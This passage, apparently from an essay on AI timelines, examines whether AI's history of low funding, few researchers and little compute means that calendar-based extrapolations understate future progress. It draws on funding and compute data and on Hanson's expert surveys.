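# Extrapolating AI progress from a history of low investment

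## The argument from low past investment

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, when a group of scientists met at Dartmouth College in the United States. Building a machine with human-level ability has always been one of its central aims. For most of its history, the field had little money, few researchers and computers that were very slow by today's standards. Funding, the number of researchers and computer speed have since grown fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

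Many forecasters predict AI progress by extrapolating from how far the field has come in a given number of years. If people put little effort into the field for most of those years, its past pace may be a poor guide to what a much better-funded field will do. Forecasters disagree about how large a correction this calls for, and even about whether to expect faster or slower progress.

Forecasters usually want to date the arrival of human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, also requires that the AI cost no more than the person would.

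### Two ways to extrapolate

To extrapolate is to find a regularity in past data and assume that it continues, which is usually pictured as extending a straight line on a graph. A line that has been steady for many years often stays steady for another year or two, according to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the same page, it is harder to know which height of the line corresponds to an important event in the world.

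In a *calendar extrapolation*, the forecaster assumes the same amount of progress per year as in the past. A current example uses the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and a doubling of the leading models' horizon about every 196 days since 2019. The forecast simply extends that rate, so five doublings, in a little under three years, would take the horizon from 320 minutes to roughly 170 hours, a month of working time.

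The weakness of a calendar extrapolation is that its forecast depends on the starting year. METR's doubling time drops to 131 days if the line starts in 2023, and to 89 days if it starts in 2024. The wait for month-long tasks then shrinks to under two years for the 2023 line, or little more than one for the 2024 line. The pace has changed, and a calendar extrapolation cannot explain why.

Other calendar extrapolations rest on judgement. A *fractional-progress estimate* is an expert's opinion of how much of the distance to human-level ability a field covered in a given period. If a field covered 10% in twenty years, the whole distance would take two hundred years at that rate. The economist Robin Hanson used this method to reach a forecast of centuries.

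In an *input-based extrapolation* the forecaster assumes a stable relation between progress and the resources spent, and projects those resources. The *inputs* are chiefly money, researchers' time and computing power. Forecasters count researchers' time in *researcher-years* (one researcher working for one year) and the amount of computation, or *compute*, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the method to METR's measure with one line of algebra:

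future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and its doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. Their model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that only compute limits those experiments. As they point out, that assumption is contestable, and it rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the research themselves.

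The two methods give the same answer unless the growth rate of inputs changes, which is why the history of investment matters.

Input-based forecasts can be wrong even when they project the inputs well, because they must also estimate how much progress those inputs will produce. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that two well-known forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and by Davidson, were close on how much companies would spend and what computing would cost. Both badly underestimated improvements in algorithms, forecasting efficiency gains of 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%.

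### The premises

Written out in full, the argument from low past investment has five premises:

1. Progress in AI depends on the inputs to research more than on the passing of years.
2. For most of the field's history those inputs were small.
3. They have since grown greatly.
4. More input brings faster progress.
5. The growth in inputs will last long enough to matter.

If all five hold, progress will be faster than its past average, and extrapolating by calendar time from the slow decades gives too late a date for human-level AI.

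Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick (2014) gave an early statement of the first premise in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. They observed that some people forecast AI by what the field has accomplished per calendar year, and argued that funding, computing power and researcher-years, adjusted for the quality of the researchers, are more relevant. In a footnote, they also included theory borrowed from other fields, such as statistical methods, which does not appear in AI budgets.

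They did not conclude from this that AGI was near. They wrote that using inputs for prediction would require knowing how many dollars, researcher-years and computing cycles it took at various times in the past to produce the progress people saw. They looked for such data and judged what they found too weak for a firm conclusion. They therefore proposed measuring progress against inputs instead of years, but did not estimate how much progress a given amount of input produces.

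Max Roser's 2023 article for Our World in Data, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, supplied the second and third premises. Roser reported that corporate investment in AI was about 30 times higher in 2021 than eight years earlier, which is growth of roughly 50% a year. The figure is adjusted only for general inflation, because no price index for AI goods exists, so it measures growth in what the money could have bought in the wider economy. The price of computing was falling, so the increase measured in computing was larger.

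Roser argues that AI developed rapidly on a small budget, so a large budget is a reason to expect rapid development to continue. The argument usually comes with the opposite view of the past, in which low investment explains why AI progress was slow. Both versions make the same kind of inference, and both depend on the fourth premise. A thirtyfold rise in spending could speed up progress a great deal, or it could do little more than maintain the old pace if research has strongly *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less progress than the one before. Roser concludes only that rapid progress will continue, and attaches no date to this prediction.

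There is some long-run evidence for the first premise. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treated AI research like an industry that turns two inputs into an output:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Here K is the stock of computing power, L the number of people in relevant occupations, A a general productivity term, and Y some measure of AI output, such as papers, patents or scores on standard tests. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' output that goes on pay, about 80%, and were not chosen to fit the AI data. The formula tracks papers and patents well over several decades. Even in the *AI winters*, when funding for and interest in AI research fell sharply (1974–1980 and 1987–2000 by the paper's dating), output was about what the formula predicts from the inputs.

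That is suggestive, but it does not yet vindicate the argument. Before 2000 the series has only one data point per decade, so very few fall in the AI winters. Papers are also an odd measure of progress, since more researchers will write more papers whether or not the field advances. The formula is a looser fit for test performance, which is closer to what forecasters care about. Performance doubled around every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula implies, while papers and patents doubled every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that part of the gap comes from their assumption that AI takes a constant share of all computing, when its share actually rose steeply after 2010. If they are right, performance sped up when the inputs did, which would favour the argument.

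### How effort piles up in the recent past

The number of years spent on AI research can be a misleading measure of the effort put into it, because growing effort is concentrated in recent years. Suppose that effort has always grown by 11% a year. Over ten years it multiplies by 1.11^10, or about 2.84. All the effort up to ten years ago is therefore 1 ÷ 2.84, or about 35%, of the total to date, and the other 65% falls in the last ten years. For any yearly growth rate g, the share in the last ten years is 1 − (1 + g)^−10.

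The 11% growth rate is realistic for researchers. Davidson chose it because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades, though figures from other sources ranged from 3% to 21%. Money and compute have grown much faster in recent years, so a rate of 30% belongs in the table as well.

| Yearly growth in effort | Share of all effort so far that falls in the last ten years | Effort in the next ten years, compared with all effort so far |
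|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 0.3 times |
| 11% | 65% | 1.8 times |
| 21% | 85% | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 93% | 13 times |

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the same calculation for science as a whole in 1961, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Sinick reproduce. The number of scientists had doubled about every 15 years, so seven-eighths of all scientists up to that time had entered science within the previous 45 years, and most of those were still alive. Price therefore wrote that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time.

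If research effort has grown 11% a year, about two-thirds of all the work in AI's seventy-year history was done in the last ten years. A forecaster who averages progress over the full seventy years therefore gives six-sevenths of the weight to the first sixty, when researchers did only about a third of the work.

With steady 11% annual growth, the last ten years always hold 65% of all effort to date, so a forecaster could have produced the same figure in 1976 or 1996. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that progress must now speed up. That depends on whether progress is proportional to the absolute amount of effort or to its percentage increase. If each researcher-year contributes equally, the next decade should bring nearly twice as much progress as the field has made in its whole history. If equal percentage increases in effort produce equal progress, the next decade should bring as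 much as the last one did, as the calendar extrapolation predicts.

Davidson takes the second view. In his framework, a *trial* is a unit of time or effort that might have produced AGI but did not, and the *first-trial probability* is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failures are seen. When he counts trials by research effort, each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far is one trial. Steady growth of 11% a year therefore gives between ten and eleven trials every year, and growth of 30% gives about 26. By this count, a field that has always been small and has grown at a constant rate gives no reason to expect faster progress in the future. The third premise needs a stronger form, in which the growth rate itself has risen.

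### An adjustment in both directions

Suppose effort grew by 11% a year for decades and then by 30%. A forecaster who measured the pace in the first period would expect ten or eleven trials a year, which would be too low for the second period by a factor of two and a half. One who measured it during the surge would expect 26, which would eventually be too high by the same factor if growth fell back to 11%. If slow progress on small budgets may understate future speed, then a fast trend that depends on a spending surge may overstate it for the same reason.

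Growth in one input has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still very fast but slower than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* data. Growth in time horizons, however, recently sped up from about threefold a year to about tenfold. The early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of this jump to a quick expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could expand it quickly while it took up a small part of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do, so the post expected time horizons to return to their slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

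The post also raises a problem for input-based forecasting. Growth in time horizons sped up while growth in total compute spending did not, so progress per unit of compute must have improved. The ratio in Whitfill and colleagues' formula was therefore less stable than it looked, at least for those two years.

AI may also become an input to its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast built on METR's data, treats METR's projection as incomplete because it depends only on calendar time. Limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy could slow the trend, while AI systems that do part of the research could speed it up by adding labour without more hiring.

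Roser expects the larger inputs to keep progress rapid. The AI Futures forecasters also count AI systems' work as an input, which can bring human-level AI sooner than human effort alone would. By contrast, Whitfill and colleagues calculate long delays if growth in compute slows. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects the industry's growth to slow as that of internet companies did after 2000, and gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

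## How small the field was and how fast it grew

When forecasters call early AI research small, they may mean that it had few resources or that its resources grew slowly. Often only one of these is true. For example, a field that goes from ten researchers to twenty in five years is tiny but growing fast.

The difference matters because, if Davidson is right to count effort in percentage increases, the argument requires growth to have sped up, in addition to a low level in the past.

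### Public money

The 1956 Dartmouth meeting had a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, about $90,000 in 2025 dollars. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, describes the AI project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957 as having one room, a secretary, two programmers, a machine for punching cards and some graduate students to supervise.

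The scale of AI funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, opened an office for computing. DARPA then supplied most US funding for AI until the 1990s. At MIT it supported Project MAC, which mainly developed ways for many people to share one computer and spent about a third of its budget on AI. In the 1970s DARPA paid for a five-year programme on speech recognition, and in 1983 it announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government attempt to build computers suited to logical reasoning, ran over much of the same period and cost a little over 50 billion yen.

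| Programme | Cost at the time | Average per year in 2025 dollars (US consumer prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Project MAC, AI share (1960s) | about $0.8 million a year | $8 million |
| DARPA speech programme (from 1971) | $3 million a year | $21 million |
| Fifth Generation (1982–1992) | about $400 million in total | $90 million |
| Strategic Computing (plan of 1983) | $1 billion in total | $270 million |
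| All US federal funding for AI research (1988) | $274 million | $750 million |

Strategic Computing also paid for chips, parallel computers and networks, so its budget overstates what went to AI. The federal total leaves out spending by companies, so the true total for the 1980s was higher by an unknown amount. Many corporations spent heavily in that decade on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and venture capitalists then invested too.

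These sums were low, but they grew quickly for a time. Federal funding rose 27% a year, or 23% after inflation, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. A forecaster in 1988 who looked only at growth would have seen a boom, but it did not last. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, after doubts spread about what expert systems could do.

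The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at US universities, provides a steadier series. Muehlhauser and Sinick found that the NSF division containing AI had $169 million in 2011, up 530% in 15 years, or about 13% a year before adjusting for inflation. Only one of the division's three programmes was clearly AI. If it received a third of the money, AI got $56 million, or 9% of what NSF spent on computer science.

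AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, a web page from an AI forecasting project, continues the series to 2017, when NSF requested $207 million for the division. Growth after 2011 was only about 3% a year, so public money, at least from this source, had almost levelled off by the time private money took over.

### Private money

Investors put about $5 billion into AI startups in 2016, according to the same AI Impacts page, which uses data from the market research firm CB Insights. That was more than eight times the 2012 figure. AI Impacts gives the growth rate as around 50% a year, but it calculates that over five years. The 2012 and 2016 totals are four years apart, so the rate is nearly 70% a year.

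The startup figures measure research only loosely. They include companies that applied existing methods to advertising or healthcare, and they exclude what large technology companies spent on their own laboratories. The corporate investment series from Our World in Data is broader. It rose about thirtyfold in the eight years to 2021, mostly from 2018 onwards. But it too measures money put into companies, which may spend it on sales staff rather than experiments.

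Since then funding has grown again, and most of it goes to a few companies. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that generative AI companies raised about $70 billion in the second quarter of 2026, half as much as in the first. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion of that. Investors made 18 deals that quarter, averaging almost $4 billion each, compared with 658 deals averaging under $8 million in 2016.

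### Research spending and data centres

The largest figures cited are for capital spending, most of which now goes on data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, including about $220 billion by Amazon and $170 billion by Microsoft, figures also reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

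These sums cover more than research. Much of the equipment serves customers, and much of it is unrelated to the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommendation systems, among others.

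The five developers also use much of their share of compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so about 60% went to research. If the other three companies divided their compute similarly, research at all five used less than about 30% of the world's AI compute.

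How a company divides its computing spending between research and serving customers depends heavily on how many customers it has. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, and both had much less revenue than Anthropic. Minimax spent $142 million on computing for research and $38 million on serving customers in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and $9 million on serving customers in the first half of that year.

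As a company gains customers, its total compute can grow faster than its research compute. OpenAI's total compute rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, but research used a smaller share of it in 2025 than in 2024. Research compute therefore grew more slowly than the total in 2025. A forecaster who used total compute as the input would overstate how fast the research effort grew.

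Even after this correction, research spending has risen enormously. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than either of the large drug companies Merck and Eli Lilly. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the 1988 US federal AI research budget, adjusted for inflation, in about two weeks.

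OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has also tripled each year over the longer run. The totals for both OpenAI and Anthropic include the computing used to serve customers.

### People and publications

The number of researchers does not rise as fast as spending, because researchers have become very expensive. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that the company pays over $100,000 per employee per month. At that rate, a billion dollars employs about 830 people for a year. Anyone who thinks researcher-years drive progress should measure the field's growth by the number of researchers, or by something that closely tracks it.

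Counts of AI researchers are surprisingly poor. Muehlhauser and Sinick approached the question indirectly in 2014 by comparing AI with computer science as a whole, on the reasoning that errors in a database would affect both and partly cancel out. Most of their comparisons gave about a tenth:

- AI had 8% of computer science journals, or 13% with neighbouring subjects such as computer vision included.
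- It had about 10% of publications, or 20% on the wider definition.
- A professional society for computational intelligence had about 7,000 members, 8% of the membership of its computer science counterpart.
- AI researchers had won 13% of Turing Awards, the leading prize in computer science, which suggests that the work was of similar quality.

The count of organisations differed greatly from the other comparisons. The database listed 63% as many organisations for AI as for all of computer science, and almost twice as many on the wider definition. Muehlhauser and Sinick could not explain the discrepancy and gave it little weight.

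The United States had 26,700 computer and information scientists in research jobs at the time, so a tenth of computer science would have been only about 2,700 people.

There is no equally broad figure for today, but one company's spending allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's non-computing costs at $2.9 billion in 2025. At the later cost of $100,000 per person per month, that would cover about 2,400 staff, roughly as many people as the 2014 estimate gives for the whole US field. The actual number could be lower, because some of the money went on other things, or higher, because pay per person may have been lower in 2025. Many of the staff are also not researchers.

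Forecasters mostly measure the field's growth by its publications. Muehlhauser and Sinick did not estimate growth in the number of AI researchers. As a very weak substitute, they gave only the growth in researchers of all kinds in rich countries, which was 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005. Their publication data are more informative. The number of AI publications more than doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, which is at least 15% a year and at least 64-fold overall. From 1995 to 2010, it grew by about 50% every five years, or 8% a year.

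Early AI research was small but grew quickly. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, searched 137 million peer-reviewed publications for 214 phrases connected with AI. Matching publications made up 0.02% of the total in 1960 and stayed below 1% until 1995, even after thirty years of rapid growth. Within computer science, AI's share fell from 3.7% in 1970 to 1.9% in 1980, then rose to 6.9% in 1990 and 16% in 2010.

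By these figures, AI research effort grew faster, in percentage terms, in the decades before 1995 than in the fifteen years after. This weakens one common version of the argument, that AI stood still for decades because nobody was adding to the effort.

Hajkowicz and colleagues found that AI publications grew by an average of 26% a year from 2017 to 2021, compared with 17% for all the years before, and that more than half of all AI publications since 1960 appeared in those five years. But their count also included papers that only used AI, so a dental study that applied an off-the-shelf neural network would count the same as a paper that improved neural networks.

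The spread of AI across subjects suggests that this inflates the recent figures a good deal. Between 2015 and 2021, AI's share of publications rose by half in computer science, from 17% to 26%, while in materials science it more than quadrupled, from 0.9% to 4.1%. Hajkowicz and colleagues attribute the recent growth partly to free software tools. The number of people who work on AI itself has probably grown more slowly than 26% a year, and it is hard to tell from publications whether that growth has sped up much.

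### Computing power

The change in growth rate is clearest in computing. The usual measure is *training compute*, the number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

The computing that researchers used doubled every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. This growth came mainly from better computers, with little increase in spending. Still, that pace multiplies compute by about 1.5 each year, or a billionfold in fifty years. Compute started from almost nothing and was by far the fastest-growing input of the early decades.

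The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated in November 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on record, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Most of this growth in training compute now comes from higher spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and each year since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much computing as the year before. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold. If spending on training had stayed flat, compute would have grown by only about half each year, much as it did before 2010. The trend therefore broke largely because companies became willing to spend more.

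Training compute is an imperfect measure of research input. It includes only the run that produces a finished model, but most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to other work, mainly experiments. Companies now also disclose less, and Epoch AI has only limited data on the leading closed models after early 2025, so the largest known run may be much smaller than the largest actual one.

Figures for a company's whole stock of chips avoid the first problem, but they again count research and customer service together. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI calculates that a company with one million could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

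The stronger form of the third premise, that growth has sped up, therefore holds well for computing and private investment. For researchers, the evidence is publication counts, which may mostly reflect AI's spread into other subjects. How much the history of low investment should change a forecast depends on which input matters most. In the formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used, labour has four times the weight of computing, so a surge mainly in computing would raise output much less than one would expect from the spending figures. Forecasters who think progress depends mainly on computing will expect a much larger increase.

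In the table, a growth factor of 1.5 means each year's figure is 1.5 times the previous year's. Amounts of money are not adjusted for inflation unless marked.

| Input | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| US federal funding for AI research | 1984–1988 | 1.27 |
| DARPA information sciences budget | 1991–1996 | 0.91 |
| NSF division containing AI | 1996–2011 | 1.13 |
| NSF division containing AI | 2011–2017 | 1.03 |
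| Startup deals, by value | 2012–2016 | 1.7 |
| Corporate investment, after inflation | 2013–2021 | 1.5 |
| Capital spending of four technology companies | third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing, including service to customers | 2023–2026 | 4 |
| AI publications | 1965–1995 | at least 1.15 |
| AI publications | 1995–2010 | 1.08 |
| Publications that mention AI, all subjects | 1960–2016 | 1.17 |
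| Publications that mention AI, all subjects | 2017–2021 | 1.26 |
| Training compute, notable systems | before 2010 | 1.5 |
| Training compute, notable systems | 2010 to about 2022 | 4 |
| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 |

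## Estimating how far the field has come per decade

Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, made the best-known fractional-progress estimate. He asked people with about twenty years in a branch of AI how far it had come toward human-level ability in that time. Most said 5 or 10% of the way. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries.

### Hanson's survey

Hanson (2012) wrote *AI Progress Estimate* just after attending a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that the area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as picking out something important. He thought progress had arguably slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988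 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance.

A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Hanson then put the question to experts he met at workshops, at private events and after talks, and added their answers to his post until 2017. He asked about each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that people could not look back and pick out areas that happened to do well.

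The last column of the table assumes an unchanged pace. It divides twenty years by the answer and subtracts the twenty years already gone.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and several conference attendees | probability in AI | 5–10% | none | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | analogical reasoning | 5% | none | 380 |
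| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | knowledge representation | 10% | none | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | computer-assisted training | under 1% | – | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | natural language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | constraint satisfaction | already past human level | – | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | early human vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
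| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | none in particular | 5% | – | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | big data analysis | 5% | faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | language | 10% | faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | robotics | 5% | faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | – | over 3,980 |

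The sample is weak because it includes only about fifteen people, most of whom Hanson happened to meet. Their answers also conflict where they should agree. Rossi thought that constraint reasoning (finding values that satisfy a set of conditions) had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. Faltings and Kautz thought that machines had reached human level twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which is nearly the same subject. Cardie's answer on language implies 80 more years, while Kautz's implies 180.

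Even a small disagreement has a large effect, because the forecast varies inversely with the estimate of progress. People probably can't reliably tell 5% of the way from 10%, yet choosing one over the other moves the date by two centuries.

Four respondents, who answered between 2014 and 2016, noticed acceleration, and three of them placed it within the previous few years. None of the 2012 respondents noticed any. The introduction to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* still mentions only one respondent who saw acceleration, though the table beneath it lists four.

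### Shorter estimates from a larger survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a more exact version of the question. Each respondent named a subfield, then estimated how much of the gap between software's ability when they joined the subfield and human ability at the same tasks had closed by 2016.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) converts the answers from both surveys into waiting times, counted from 2020.

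| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 2016, answers about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years | 2052 |
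| 2016, answers about narrower subfields | 70 | 44 years | 2064 |

An answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly the 372-year figure, because it implies 400 years in total, minus the 20 already gone and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. For someone with exactly twenty years in a subfield, a wait of 142 years corresponds to an answer of about 12%. The veterans in the two surveys therefore disagreed less than the waiting times suggest. The 2016 veterans' answers also came from only eight people.

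These dates assume an unchanged pace. They also assume, as AI Impacts states, that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But human-level ability in a few subfields might be enough, or an important subfield might not exist yet. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that a broadly capable AI needs human-level ability in most subfields, so it should take longer than the two to four centuries he expects half of them to take.

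The answers about machine learning as a whole are odd. If the whole field reached human level, each of its branches should have done so too, so the wait for the whole should be at least as long as the wait for a typical branch. Respondents implied the opposite, 32 years against 44. (The two groups add up to 139 answers, more than the 107 in the full calculation, so either some answers count twice or one of the totals is wrong.)

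On the other hand, the 36-year median gives the same date, 2056, as the same survey's direct question, to which the median respondent in 2016 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years. But other wordings of the direct question produced other dates, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal suggested that the last twenty years contained a long stretch without much progress, followed by a short burst. That would explain why veterans' answers imply a much longer wait, since they average over the whole period, while newer people saw only the burst.

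Two researchers can describe the same history correctly and still reach very different estimates. Suppose a subfield covers 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout has seen an average of 1 percentage point a year, and at that pace the remaining 80 points would take 80 years. One who joined for the last five years has seen 3 points a year and expects the rest to take about 27 years.

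The reports of acceleration fit this explanation. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was speeding up, as did four of the nine who answered Hanson's question. But AI Impacts also says that newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen, and that a recent burst may not last. If so, the veterans' longer estimates could be the better guide.

The history of inputs gives Bergal some support. Hanson's 2012 respondents looked back over 1992–2012, and training compute began growing faster only around 2010. A researcher who joined the field in 2010 and answered in 2016 had seen only the years of faster growth.

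### Past booms and small steps

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson argued that people answering a broad question about the future rely on simple theories and forget the messy details. Someone who has spent twenty years on a hard problem remembers all the obstacles that remain. He therefore trusts veterans' reports about their own subfields more than their direct forecasts, which tend to cluster around 40 or 50 years.

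As evidence, he pointed out that direct forecasts contradict each other. Researchers predict that it will take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything, although the job losses should follow closely.

A more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute raises a similar puzzle. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, economists projected growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050, even assuming that by 2030 AI outperforms top humans in research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks. Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, expects the economy to double every few months once AI can build and run factories. The economists may have good reasons to expect so little growth, or they may not have fully imagined the scenario.

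Hanson's second argument draws on past waves of excitement about AI, which he listed in the 2019 interview as occurring in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to demonstrations of things machines couldn't do before. Hanson was caught up in such a wave himself in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old physics student. He read about new AI programs, concluded that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He also recalled in Reason magazine that many of those who warned about automation in the 1960s were leading academics.

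This is a good reason not to infer much from an impressive demonstration, but a weaker reason to expect the current boom to end like the others, because this one is so much larger. A single company now spends in about two weeks what the US government spent on AI research in a year at the height of the 1980s boom. People were still debating the comparison with earlier booms in the summer of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) raised the possibility that the year was another hype cycle, then reviewed the new evidence that AI progress had sped up.

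Hanson's third argument is that innovation is rarely *lumpy*, meaning it seldom comes in a few large jumps. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it will arrive in one leap that is equally likely to happen in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 5% over the next decade. If it needs thousands of small advances, the random variation mostly averages out. The wait might be 10% longer or shorter than 200 years, and the chance of human-level AI in the next decade is practically zero.

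He supports this with data from outside AI. The best locomotive of each period improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. In every academic field, including mathematics, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. Hanson later extended the claim to recent machine learning. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him describing current systems as close to each other in ability and gradually improving.

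He did accept that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, looked like a jump. But he recalled a blog post that said AlphaGo was on trend if one plotted Go ability against computing power rather than the year.

Hanson offered this as evidence that progress is smooth, but it is also evidence against his forecast. If ability rises smoothly with computing and unevenly with time, then a surge in computing brings faster progress per year without any single large advance. He seems to have seen the general problem, since he limited his method to periods in which the problems, tools, people and incentives stay much the same: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." The disagreement is almost entirely about whether a many-thousandfold increase in training compute counts as a change of regime.

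### The computing that 372 years would bring

Critics of the forecast have replied by taking it literally. If the pace is to stay the same for 372 years, whatever sustained it must presumably continue too. From 1992 to 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. This is a cautious figure, since training compute would have grown about 4,000-fold at the pre-2010 pace. Over 372 years, or 18.6 such periods, thousandfold growth in each period would multiply computing power by about 10^56.

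The critics then did the sum more carefully, rounding down as they went:

1. The world economy has grown about 3.5% a year. If the budget of the largest training run keeps pace with it, the budget grows by a factor of 1.035^372, or more than 10^5.
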